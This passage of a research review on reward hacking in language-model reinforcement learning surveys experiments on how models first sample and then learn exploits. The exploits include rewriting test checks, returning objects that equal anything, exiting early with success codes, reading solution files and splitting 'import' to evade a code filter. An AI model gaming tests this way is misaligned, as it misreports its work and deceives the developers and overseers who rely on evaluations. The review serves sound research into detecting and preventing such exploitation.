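| 15 | 56 | 62.5% | 74.0% of the way through |
| 44 | 192 | 16.7% | 41.0% of the way through |

Three out of four cases is too small a sample to show much, but the drop from 35 of 56 (63%) at checkpoint 15 to 32 of 192 (17%) at checkpoint 44 is too large to be chance. EleutherAI concludes that early exploits looked accidental and only later ones looked deliberate.

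Some of these exploits may not be quite accidental. EleutherAI's main analyses left out the two kinds that poor code often produces by accident, such as programs that run slowly enough to trigger a faulty timeout rule. Many of the remaining kinds are hard to produce by chance. In one, the verifier passes the expected answer to any function that accepts a certain extra argument, and the exploit works only if the function returns that answer. The prompts presented such details as if they were part of the specification, so the model may have followed them as ordinary requirements.

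Models may have planned other early exploits without using any of the searched words. In Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment, GPT-OSS-120b usually wrote that it could cheat before doing so, but they never saw Kimi K2.5 do this. But Kimi once got past a check for forbidden code by writing "import" and "lib" as separate pieces of text and joining them, which a word search would classify as an accident.

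The larger limitation is that EleutherAI used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, so no evaluator rewarded the model's outputs. The earliest checkpoints should still be informative about first exploits, because training had barely changed the model. The later shift towards deliberate exploitation is less informative, because the examples may have caused it. In reinforcement learning, rewarding an accidental exploit also reinforces the harmless reasoning that preceded it, so deliberate exploitation might develop more slowly.

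Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, provide evidence from reinforcement learning that at first seems to favour plans. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming contest problems with incomplete tests that left open three exploits, none of which the prompts mentioned. A program could return an object that compares as equal to anything, exit early with a success code, or add a configuration file to tamper with the test run.

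At each checkpoint, Beigi and colleagues showed the model a solution and asked whether it solved the task, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and how it could pass without solving the task. Two other AI models graded the answers. The model's ability to judge correctness crossed their threshold at about step 27, to predict the evaluator's verdict at step 47, and to explain an exploit at step 103. Sustained exploitation began at step 164. They conclude that a learned model of the evaluator comes before reward hacking.

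But by "sustained" they mean a hack rate of at least 25% at two consecutive evaluations, and individual exploits appeared much earlier. In their example, the policy submitted the object that equals anything at step 40, before it could reliably predict the evaluator's verdict. Its reasoning described the object as a correct way to match the target. At step 80 the reasoning contained doubts, and by step 140 it stated that the program did not sort the list but would pass. Across a fixed set of exploits, the share that the model's reasoning defended as correct fell from 82% at step 40 to 14% at step 200. Exploits appeared first and the model came to understand them as they spread, which fits EleutherAI's account quite well.

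Their comparison of model sizes can't show whether understanding or exploitation came first either, because it relies on measurements from the end of training. The two clearly go together. A model with 1.5 billion parameters could explain only 10% of the test exploits and had a hack rate of 8%, while the figures were 62% and 48% for 7 billion parameters, and 78% and 65% for 14 billion. The questions used to test understanding also introduce the idea of a limited evaluator, so they measure what a model can recognise when asked. A hack rate of 8% is high for a model with so little measurable understanding, but some of those cases may have been ordinary bugs, because Beigi and colleagues count any program that passes most of the incomplete tests and almost none of the complete ones as a hack.

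Exploits look more deliberate after a policy has practiced them. At step 180, Beigi and colleagues made copies of the 14-billion-parameter model and closed two of the three loopholes for each. Every copy switched to the exploit that still worked, and its ability to explain that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of it. Another copy trained on the complete tests for 80 steps, which cut its hack rate from 40% to 3%. When the faulty tests returned, the rate climbed back to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. The waiting-time arithmetic explains part of that speed, because at a rate of 3%, a step of 256 rollouts would already contain about eight exploits, and the policy would not have to wait to sample one.

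### Forecasting exploits before they appear

If developers could measure tiny base rates cheaply, they could identify risky training runs in advance. EleutherAI tried to do this with importance sampling, which makes a rare event common on purpose and then corrects for it. The method supplies the first few words of the model's reasoning, chosen because they tend to lead to an exploit, and lets the model finish. Each resulting exploit then counts with the weight

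probability that the model writes those words ÷ probability that their source writes them

If the model would begin a response that way once in a million times and the source does so once in a hundred, each exploit counts as 0.0001 of an exploit. The source was a second copy of the model that EleutherAI had fine-tuned to produce exploits without reasoning. When this copy was allowed to reason again, its reasoning leaned towards exploits but still resembled the original model's.

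The estimates should be right on average, but at the three earliest checkpoints they were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. At the first checkpoint, the method estimated the exploit's probability at 0.000000003, while direct sampling gave 0.00029. In a run with 256 rollouts per step, the expected wait for the first exploit would be 1.3 million steps at the estimated rate and 13 at the sampled rate. Later estimates were too high, and one reached 1.4, which is impossible for a probability.

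EleutherAI traces the early errors to the same pattern as in the word search. Most early exploits followed ordinary reasoning, but the supplied openings were about exploiting the verifier from the start, so the method missed the most common route to an exploit. It did better on four kinds of more complicated exploit that did not appear before checkpoint 25. At that checkpoint, the method estimated their rate at 0.00081 and the measured rate was 0.00099, although its estimates for all kinds of exploit were improving by then.

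The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. EleutherAI used the change over the first few checkpoints to predict which kinds of exploit would later exceed a rate of 10%. With slightly more data, the method ranked every kind that later exceeded 10% above every kind that did not. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the opening words instead, the ranking was no better than chance. But the test had only 16 cases, and eight of the ten negative cases came from a model that had not trained on exploits. The task was therefore mostly to identify which model was learning to exploit, which EleutherAI calls much easier than forecasting within a real reinforcement learning run.

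Beigi and colleagues' questions helped predict later hacking in actual reinforcement learning. Among checkpoints with a hack rate below 5%, the average rate 20 steps later was 37% where the model could explain many exploits and 5% where it could explain few. This comparison holds the current hack rate fixed but not the training step. Understanding and exploitation both increase over time, so part of the difference may only reflect how far training had progressed. Both forecasting methods also start from a collection of known exploits, which a developer worried about an undiscovered fault in an evaluator does not have.

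## What makes discovery more likely

Researchers have studied what raises the base rate of an exploit in two ways. Some train a policy against a faulty evaluator, change one condition between runs and record whether an exploit takes hold. Others give tasks with loopholes to models that developers have already released, and count how often the models exploit them. The second method takes fewer resources and covers much larger models. It also measures the base rate from which further training in the same environment would start. But it can't show how a model acquired the tendency, because earlier training may already have rewarded similar exploits.

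Only some conditions have a direct test, in which researchers changed the condition and kept the rest of the set-up the same:

| Condition | Changed between training runs | Changed in tests of finished models |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of the exploit | Yes | No |
| Documents that describe exploits | Not on their own | No |
| Task difficulty | Yes | Yes |
| Capability | Yes, in games and simulators | No, only comparisons of different models |
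| Access to tests and answers | Only by closing a loophole completely | Yes |
| Wording of the prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Memory of earlier attempts | No | No, every run had it |

### The base rate and the evaluator's error rate

An exploit earns its first reward only if the policy samples it and the evaluator accepts it, so discovery should depend jointly on how often each happens. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with an AI judge as the only source of reward. The judge compared each response with a reference answer. The exploits were responses that contained no answer, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:".

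Lyu and colleagues sorted these empty responses into 14 patterns. Before training, they measured how often the policy produced each pattern (p) and how often the judge accepted it (a). With 256 responses per training step, they define a pattern's exposure as

exposure = 256 × p × a

Exposure is the expected number of rewarded exploits in each of the first steps. A pattern that makes up 2% of responses and fools the judge half the time has an exposure of 2.56.

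Without intervention, the policy wrote the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so their combined exposure would be below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted them all. In three control runs of 300 steps against the most vulnerable judge, no exploit took hold. Lyu and colleagues therefore raised p deliberately. They created three starting policies by fine-tuning the original on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by exploits. Each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one policy, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third.

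An exploit then took hold in 12 of 33 runs. We count an exploit as having taken hold if its share of responses to held-out problems rose by at least 5 percentage points and stayed there for two evaluations. In all 12 runs, the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only six of them, and the pattern the policy wrote most often came first in only two. In six more runs, Lyu and colleagues planted two patterns at a time, one with the higher p and the other with the higher a. They recorded their predictions before training, and the pattern with the higher product came first every time.

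A judge's accuracy is a poor guide to its safety. One judge classified 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly and another 93.3%, but the more accurate judge accepted the single brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other. Training the same three policies on hard problems led to exploitation in all three runs with the more accurate judge and in one of three with the other.

The experiment is less conclusive about whether a higher dose makes exploitation more likely overall. In the main test, at least seven of the nine patterns that took hold had received the highest dose, but the result narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.056). The exposure needed for an exploit to spread depends on the set-up. No pattern with a starting exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs, but the fake test function in the LeetCode environment had an exposure of at most 0.23 and still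 spread in every run without a countermeasure.

### Exploits in the fine-tuning data

Exploits can also enter the training data by accident. Before reinforcement learning, developers often fine-tune a model on solutions written by a stronger model, called the teacher. If the teacher sometimes exploits the tests, a model trained on its solutions can learn to do the same.

Countdown-Code measures this with the number game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The model receives two files, one with the numbers and the target and one with the function that checks the answer, and returns edited versions of both. It can therefore solve the puzzle, change the target, or replace the check with a function that always reports success. A separate program checks each solution against the original puzzle, so the true reward is known exactly.

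The teacher, OpenAI's o4-mini, sometimes rewrote the check when it couldn't find a solution. Khalifa and colleagues kept only the solutions that passed the tests, a common way to clean such data, but this can't remove exploits because they pass the tests too. About 1.2% of the remaining 15,599 solutions, fewer than 200, were exploits.

Without this fine-tuning, two of eight models learned to exploit the tests during reinforcement learning, while the other six improved at the puzzles. After fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions, several of those six also learned to exploit the tests, even though their initial exploit rates were close to zero. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so on 96% of puzzles in the final evaluation, but Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

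The best evidence that the exploits caused this comes from a control with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Khalifa and colleagues removed every exploit from the fine-tuning data, which had contained fewer than 200, and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Exploitation stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. With the exploits included, the same model had ended up doing almost nothing but exploiting the evaluator.

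To find out whether the more resistant models had simply seen too few exploits, Khalifa and colleagues varied the dose while keeping the fine-tuning data at 2,000 examples. These are the approximate rates of exploitation that three small models reached:

| Share of exploits in the examples | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 40% | 80% |
| 10% or 20% | 45–52% | 45–52% | 80% |

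Exploitation also began later at the lowest dose. Llama-3.2-3B, which had resisted a dose of 1.2%, ended at about 80% with any of the three higher doses, so its resistance depended partly on the dose.

However, Qwen2.5-3B was one of the two models that learned to exploit the tests without any fine-tuning, and it then did so on about 60% of puzzles, more than at any dose in the table. This may be because the fine-tuning data consisted mostly of honest solutions, which made the model better at earning reward honestly. Fine-tuning can therefore increase or decrease exploitation, depending on the examples and on what the model would have done without them.

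The examples also influenced which exploit the model used. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always replaced the check, as its teacher had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had no teacher, always changed the target. In one case it failed to reach 57 after a few attempts, so it changed the target to 175, the result of its last attempt.

### Documents that describe exploits

A model may know about an exploit without having seen it in a solution. Programming manuals explain how to end a process or configure a test framework, and both can be ways to fool a test. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study at Anthropic, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model knowledge of such exploits through either synthetic documents or the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the task). They then trained it with reinforcement learning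 on coding tasks, and it learned to use the exploits. Its behaviour outside those tasks also changed.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design with four open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. It used the same three exploits as Beigi and colleagues: the early exit, the object that equals anything and the added configuration file. In one setting, the models first trained on synthetic documents about the test environment, and the prompts during reinforcement learning did not mention exploits. After 500 steps on difficult programming contest problems, all four models were using exploits. Their programs failed when a strict evaluator, not used in training, ran them outside the test framework.

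The same documents led models to different exploits. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly exited early, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly added the configuration file. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B also exited early, but started later and did so less often. With general knowledge of the exploits, the choice evidently still depended on each model's own tendencies, whereas in Countdown-Code the model copied the teacher's specific trick.

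This experiment can't show how much the documents contributed. Hu and colleagues also trained versions without them, but they report no exploitation rates for those versions and measured only whether other AI systems copied exploits from those versions' code. Other experiments suggest that such documents are neither necessary nor sufficient. Beigi and colleagues' model learned the same three exploits without any documents. In Golechha and colleagues' experiment, GPT-OSS-120b had read about exploits but did not use them when the prompts left them out. Documents probably raise the base rate, as in EleutherAI's experiment with Qwen3-8B, but a model that has read a lot of ordinary code may already know enough without them.

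Difficulty may also have made discovery more likely in Hu and colleagues' runs. In the setting where the system prompt described the exploits, the models almost never passed the strict evaluator, so honest work earned very little reward.

### Harder tasks

The only training experiment here that isolates problem difficulty is Lyu and colleagues' study of AI judges. They sampled the untrained model eight times on each mathematics problem, then built a hard set from problems it solved once or twice and an easy set from problems it solved five to seven times. They ran 12 pairs of training runs, and the runs in each pair differed only in which set they used. In seven pairs, an exploit took hold on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened.

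Difficulty mattered because an accepted exploit gets a larger update when most other responses in its group have failed. The difference did not come from how often the policy sampled the exploits. Some patterns had exposures as high as 9.4 on the easy problems and still didn't spread, though this was almost five times the lowest exposure that was enough for a pattern to spread on the hard ones.

In finished models, difficulty also affects how often exploits appear. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on multi-step computer work such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Each task had a standard and a hard version. The hard version had up to ten times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, and more hidden checks, but the same opportunities to exploit. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls (single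 commands or file operations) on the hard versions and 12 on the standard ones.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate rose for all 13 models and roughly doubled on average, from 4.6% to 9.2%. Some models with low rates had larger relative increases. DeepSeek-V3's rate rose more than sixfold, which would shorten the average wait for a first exploit by the same factor. The increases for the two models that started at zero are too small to be significant on their own. The hard versions changed several things at once, so it's unclear from these results whether the extra work, the tighter limits or the hidden checks mattered most.

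*Hack-Verifiable Environments* has a cleaner test of difficulty, changing only one setting in each of three games. The models got fewer guesses in Wordle, more disks in the Tower of Hanoi, or a more thoroughly shuffled sliding puzzle. They could also browse a file system that contained the solution and the game's source code, which had a bug. For most of the five models and three games, exploitation rose steadily over five levels of difficulty.

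In one game of Wordle with only two guesses, a model read the source code and noticed that the program filled out short guesses with letters from the secret word. It then looked for more hints, found the answer in a file it opened, and entered that answer. Each combination of model, game and difficulty had only ten runs, so the overall trend is more reliable than any single rate. The benchmark also counts opening the solution file as an exploit, even if the model was only exploring.

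When a model struggles with a task, it therefore seems to try exploits more often, and training seems to reinforce each successful exploit more strongly. These two effects could compound in a real training run on hard tasks, though neither experiment on finished models included training.

### More capable systems

The idea that capable systems find more exploits goes back to work on much smaller networks. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulated environments: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and an Atari game. They varied the agents' capability, mostly by changing network size. For five of their nine proxy rewards, the true reward fell as capability increased, and for four of those it fell abruptly.

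One of the abrupt cases involved cars joining a motorway. The true objective included short journey times, but the proxy rewarded high average speed instead. Smaller networks steered the car they controlled into the traffic, which slowed the other cars a little. Networks above a certain size stopped the car on the slip road. The average speed rose because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down, even though the stopped car made no progress.

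Pan and colleagues also varied capability in other ways. When they gave the traffic agent finer control over acceleration, its proxy reward stayed about the same and its true reward fell. More accurate information about infections tended to have the same effect in the epidemic simulation, though the true reward fell only slightly.

Greater capability sometimes raised both the proxy reward and the true reward. In the Atari game, one proxy rewarded staying alive without shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points. However, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level and let them survive without playing.

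These agents learned a single task from scratch, so their sudden shifts don't show that a language model would change in the same way at a particular size. The evidence from language models is mixed. Beigi and colleagues found more exploitation in larger models of one family. But in Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned an exploit without fine-tuning, and the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not.

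Among finished models, ability at the task is a poor predictor of exploitation. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 had similar success rates in Thaman's tests (88.5% and 87.9%), but their exploit rates on standard tasks were 0% and 11.8%. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 58.3% of the games it played without exploits, the highest rate among 12 models, and Gemma 4 31B won 39.6%, the lowest. They exploited loopholes at nearly the same rate, 9.5% and 9.0%.

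Thaman argues that the type of training matters more, comparing DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share the same architecture and initial training on text. Developers then trained V3 mostly by supervised fine-tuning, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%), and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%).

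A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but reinforcement learning may not account for all of it. R1-Zero also didn't receive the fine-tuning that V3 did, which could explain part of the difference. Thaman therefore calls the comparison observational. The results for individual task types deserve less weight, because some of the reported rates are below 1%, even though a single exploit would be more than 1% of the cases in each type.

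Thaman found the same pattern at other companies. OpenAI's GPT-4o had an exploit rate of 0.9%, while its models that relied more on reinforcement learning ranged from 6.8% to 11.8%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a rate of 0.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.6%. But Thaman made the judgment about which models relied more on reinforcement learning, and the models compared differ in many other ways. If reinforcement learning causes the higher rates, training on one set of tasks could raise the base rate of exploits on the next, including exploits that no evaluator has yet rewarded.

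### Access to tests and answers

A policy that can read the tests can put the expected values in a lookup table, and one that can edit the tests doesn't need those values. The experiments on finished models confirm that such access matters and give some idea of how much.

Thaman's basic set-up followed common practice in public benchmarks by keeping scoring scripts and extra files in the same workspace as the task. One task asked for certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log. An honest solution took about eight tool calls, but o3 used two to list the folder, find an index that the grader used, and copy the identifiers from it. When Thaman removed the index, o3 solved the task honestly.

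Thaman tested four such restrictions, separately and together:

| Change to the environment | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random file names or markers in intermediate results | 5.2% |
| Checks on every intermediate step | 4.4% |
| No access to files beyond those the task needs | 4.1% |
| Grader outside the workspace, with protected files and strict rules for the output | 3.8% |
| All four together | 0.8% |

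Part of this drop is automatic, since a model can't read a file that isn't there. But the models still completed 82.8% of the tasks with all four restrictions, compared with 83.2% without them. Most of them evidently could do the work and had taken shortcuts only because shortcuts were available.

Models are also more likely to use an exploit that is easy to find. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* tested this in a Wordle game by hiding the solution file at six levels of difficulty. The prompt gave the file's location at the easiest level, and the model had to list the contents of its own folder at the next. At the hardest, the file was encrypted and placed among many others. Exploitation fell with each level. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 read the file in every run when the prompt gave its location, but never when they had to look for it. Reading a file that the prompt points out is barely an exploit,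 so for these two models the test may measure willingness to follow a suggestion.

Some kinds of work also give a model more contact with its own evaluation. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) tested 17 models on 38 tasks. The models exploited 30.5% of the tasks that resembled a research pipeline but only 2.9% of the more specific ones, and task type explained much more of the variation than the choice of model. In 57 of the runs with exploits, the researchers looked for the first sign that the model was working on the evaluation instead of the task, and it often appeared while the model was exploring how the scoring worked.

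However, hiding the evaluation may also encourage exploitation. Thaman also joined tasks into chains, where each step needed the previous step's results. Exploitation rose slowly up to four steps and then sharply at five. The fifth step was the first that the grader checked against data the model couldn't see, so the model could no longer confirm that its honest work would pass. Thaman argues that this uncertainty makes a shortcut more attractive. Longer chains also offer more opportunities to exploit, but that alone would produce a steadier rise. The explanation is still tentative because each model was tested on only five chains of each length.

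Training experiments have not varied access in such detail. The simplest case is the LeetCode environment, where models trained without the loophole did not learn the exploit. Khalifa and colleagues left the tests visible and editable in every run, and they leave training with hidden tests to future work. Comparing a policy trained with permission only to read the tests against one that can also edit them would be especially useful, since many real environments allow reading but not editing.

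### Instructions and memory

Telling a model not to exploit loopholes helps, during training and afterwards, but it rarely solves the problem. Hu and colleagues described three exploits in the system prompt and varied the instructions, from asking the model to use them to prohibiting them. Prohibitions made exploitation start later and happen less often, but all four models still learned it. Because even the prohibitive prompts described the exploits, the experiment can't show how prohibiting the exploits compares with not mentioning them.

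In Countdown-Code, instructions not to touch the tests kept exploitation below 20% in a model that had already seen the teacher's exploits, but they also made the model worse at the puzzles. It solved about 40% of them with the gentler wording and none with the stricter wording. Removing the exploits from the fine-tuning data worked far better.

All five models in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* used exploits less often when instructed to follow the rules, and less often still when explicitly prohibited from using exploits, though the rate did not reach zero. Pressure to win, whether from promised rewards and punishments or from a warning that a losing model would be replaced, hardly changed the rates. The Claude and Gemini models even used exploits less often under pressure.

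It is harder to tell whether memory makes discovery more likely. When the same benchmark had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 never exploited the game. The other three almost always reused an exploit once they had found it, but remembering where the solution file was would be enough to explain that. Models had both a memory and ten games in every run, so the experiment can't separate the effect of memory from the effect of having more chances to find an exploit.

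## How training makes a rare exploit common

When the policy samples an exploit and the evaluator accepts it, the update makes the exploit more likely. The size of the increase depends on the other rollouts in the group and on whether the same parameter change also favours correct responses. An exploit that starts out much rarer than honest solutions can overtake them, but often doesn't.

### One exploit in a group of eight

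Suppose the evaluator gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and k of the eight rollouts in a group pass. The mean reward is k/8 and the standard deviation is √(k(8 − k))/8. A passing rollout has a group-relative advantage of √((8 − k)/k), and a failing one has −√(k/(8 − k)).

| Rollouts that pass | Advantage of each passing rollout | Advantage of each failing rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
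| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none fail |

A lookup table has an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, if it is the only program in its group that passes the tests, but 1/√7, or about 0.38, if six correct programs also pass. The same score therefore reinforces the lookup table about seven times as strongly on a task that the policy can't otherwise solve.

Most tasks fall between these cases. If each of the other seven rollouts passes honestly half the time, the exploit's average advantage is 0.93, compared with 0.23 if each passes 90% of the time. The larger advantage on harder tasks fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that models learned to exploit an AI judge more readily on hard problems.

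When an exploit is the only rollout in a group of eight that passes, it receives the whole upward push that seven passing rollouts would have to share. This doesn't make the group's update larger overall. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the size of the update scales with the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.33 whether one rollout passes or seven do and peaks at 0.5 when the group splits evenly.

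If all eight rollouts pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. Bay and Yearick estimate that this would happen to 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates. On a task the policy never solves, no group produces an update until an exploit appears, so the exploit is the first thing the policy learns from that task. Once all eight rollouts use the exploit, the updates from that task stop again. If a correct solution appears later, it earns the same reward as the exploits, so training does not favor it.

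### Hack bias and leakage

Every passing rollout in a group has the same advantage, so advantages can't show whether exploits will displace correct answers. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin derive the condition under which the exploits' share grows. They treat training as a smooth flow in which the parameters always move in the direction that raises the acceptance rate fastest.

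Let p_G be the probability of a correct response, p_H the probability of an exploit (strictly, any accepted error) and p_N the probability of a rejected response. The acceptance rate is p = p_G + p_H, and the hacked share of accepted responses is q = p_H/p. The derivation tracks log(p_H/p_G), the log-odds that an accepted response is an exploit, which rise exactly when q rises.

Each group of responses also has a score, written s_G, s_H or s_N, which is the direction in parameter space that raises the group's log-probability fastest. A dot between two directions means their inner product, which is positive when the angle between them is less than 90 degrees and negative when it is more.

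1. Let g be the direction in which training moves. The log-odds change at the rate (s_H − s_G)·g.
2. Training raises correct responses and exploits in proportion to how common each is, at the expense of rejected ones. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, this works out as g = p(1 − p)[(s_G − s_N) + q(s_H − s_G)].
3. Substituting this into the rate gives

rate of change = p(1 − p) × [(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²]

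The hacked share grows when the sum in square brackets is positive.

The part before the plus sign is the correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive if moving from rejected responses towards correct ones also favours exploits over correct responses. Suppose most rejected programs in the prime-counting task crash. Simple programs crash less often, so a policy that learns to avoid crashes might shift towards lookup tables, which are simpler than real prime counters. If most rejected programs fail because of mistakes in their counting logic, learning to write that logic correctly would favour real counters, and the leakage would be negative.

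The part after the plus sign is the hack bias, which pushes training towards exploits. It is never negative, and if the scores stay the same, it increases with the hacked share because exploits contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted responses. Negative leakage can outweigh this pressure, so the hacked share won't necessarily keep growing.

The simplest case has one prompt and three possible responses: one correct, one exploit and one rejected. Each has its own logit, a number that sets how likely the response is relative to the others. Here the leakage is always −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so the sum is positive only when exploits make up more than half of accepted responses. The rate of change simplifies to

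(1 − p)(p_H − p_G)

Whichever of the two accepted responses starts out more common gains on the other, because the policy samples it more often and training therefore raises its logit faster. If the correct response has a probability of 0.10 and the exploit 0.01, the exploit's logit changes relative to the correct response's at a rate of 0.89 × (0.01 − 0.10), or about −0.08. The exploit still becomes more common at first, because both accepted responses take probability from the rejected one, but the correct response's probability grows faster.

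Moya and colleagues tested the full formula on a small simulated policy that chooses among 48 responses to each of eight prompts. All the responses share four trainable parameters, so raising one response also moves others. Initial acceptance was always two-thirds. They varied the hacked share, and separately the features of the rejected responses, which changes the leakage:

| Initial hacked share | Initial leakage | Initial hack bias | Sum | Correctness during training |
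|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | Rose |
| 30% | −1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | Rose, then fell |
| 50% | −1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Fell throughout |
| 30% | 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | Rose briefly, then fell |
| 30% | −3 | 1.2 | −1.8 | Rose |

The three rows that start at 30% have the same exploits, correct responses and initial probabilities. They differ only in what the policy's failures look like, and that difference determined whether correctness eventually fell. The measured hacked share therefore can't predict on its own whether an exploit will spread.

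Correctness can rise for a while even when the sum is positive. In the second row, the hacked share grew from the start, but correctness rose at first because the policy was also turning rejected responses into accepted ones.

### One exploit against many solutions

In the LeetCode environment, the fake test function appeared in under 0.1% of responses at first but eventually dominated, even though the one-prompt result implies that a rare exploit should lose to a more common correct answer. One likely reason is that the same exploit works on every problem, while each problem needs its own solution.

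A simple extension shows how much this could matter. It is an illustration and not a result from *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. Suppose there are M prompts, and each has its own logit for the correct response, but a single logit controls the exploit on all of them. Training maximises average acceptance, so each prompt contributes 1/M of the update. A correct response's logit gets that contribution from one prompt, while the exploit's logit gets it from all M. The log-odds of exploit to correct then change at the rate

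(1 − p)(p_H − p_G/M)

The exploit gains whenever p_H is greater than p_G/M. With the same probabilities as before, 0.10 for the correct response and 0.01 for the exploit, the result depends on the number of prompts:

| Prompts that share the exploit | p_G/M | Rate of change | Which gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.080 | The correct responses |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0 | Neither |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.008 | The exploit |

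With 100 prompts, an exploit that is ten times rarer than the correct answer still overtakes it. Each time the policy samples the exploit on one prompt, the update also makes it more likely on the other 99.

This fits Zhang's experiment, where bugs that each passed the tests for only one problem didn't spread. For the LeetCode environment, with 992 problems and an initial exploit rate of 0.0009, the formula predicts that the exploit becomes more common as long as the policy solves fewer than about 89% of the problems.

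That number shouldn't be read as a prediction, because the illustration relies on three idealisations:

- Correct answers share nothing. In a real model, learning to solve one problem usually helps with similar ones. If one skill solves 20 of the 100 prompts, only five separate skills compete with the exploit, which would then need a probability above 0.02 to gain. At 0.01, it loses. M is better understood as the number of separate things the policy has to learn in order to do the work honestly, which would be hard to count in a language model.
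- The prompts are symmetric. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so an exploit can gain on hard tasks while losing on easy ones.
- The gradients are exact. In real training, a policy with an exploit rate of 0.0009 and 256 rollouts per step would produce no exploit at all in about four steps out of five, then a sudden push when one appears. Early growth is therefore partly luck.

The formula in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* allows for sharing and for different prompts, but it assumes exact gradients and a verifier that never changes and never rejects a correct response. It also leaves out the optimiser's adjustments to the step size and any penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the simulated policy, ordinary steps stayed close to the smooth flow, differing by about 0.01 at the largest step size. Those steps also used exact gradients, so the result provides little evidence about the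 effect of noise in training a language model.

### Does the choice of algorithm matter?

The advantages above are calculated as in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). A common alternative, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), subtracts the mean reward of the other rollouts, rather than of the whole group, and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Bay and Yearick show that the results of subtracting these two means differ only by a constant factor, so the main difference between the methods is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

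In a group of eight, a lone success gets seven times the advantage of one among seven, with or without dividing by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean alone gives advantages of 0.875 and 0.125. The division changes how much each prompt counts. In large groups, it scales up the weight of a prompt with a 1% acceptance rate about five times as much as that of a prompt with a 50% rate. On Big-Math, Bay and Yearick estimate that dividing raises very easy and very hard prompts' share of the update from 13.9% to 24.7%. Since exploits get their largest advantages on hard prompts, we might expect GRPO, which uses this division, to be more vulnerable than RLOO.

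The one direct comparison here points the other way. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models that answer questions about images, using a deliberately extreme reward. The exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request" earned 5 points whatever the question. Other responses with "sorry" or "cannot" earned 1 point, everything else lost a point, and long responses lost more. An AI judge then estimated how often the trained models exploited the reward:

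| Algorithm | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters | Range over the three sizes tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | not stated separately | not stated separately | 48–53% |
| RLOO | not stated separately | not stated separately | 67–68% |
| DAPO | 67.2% | 45.5% | 45.5–67.2% |

DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) is a variant of GRPO that limits the size of each update differently. It was about as vulnerable as RLOO in the smallest model and slightly less vulnerable than GRPO in the largest.

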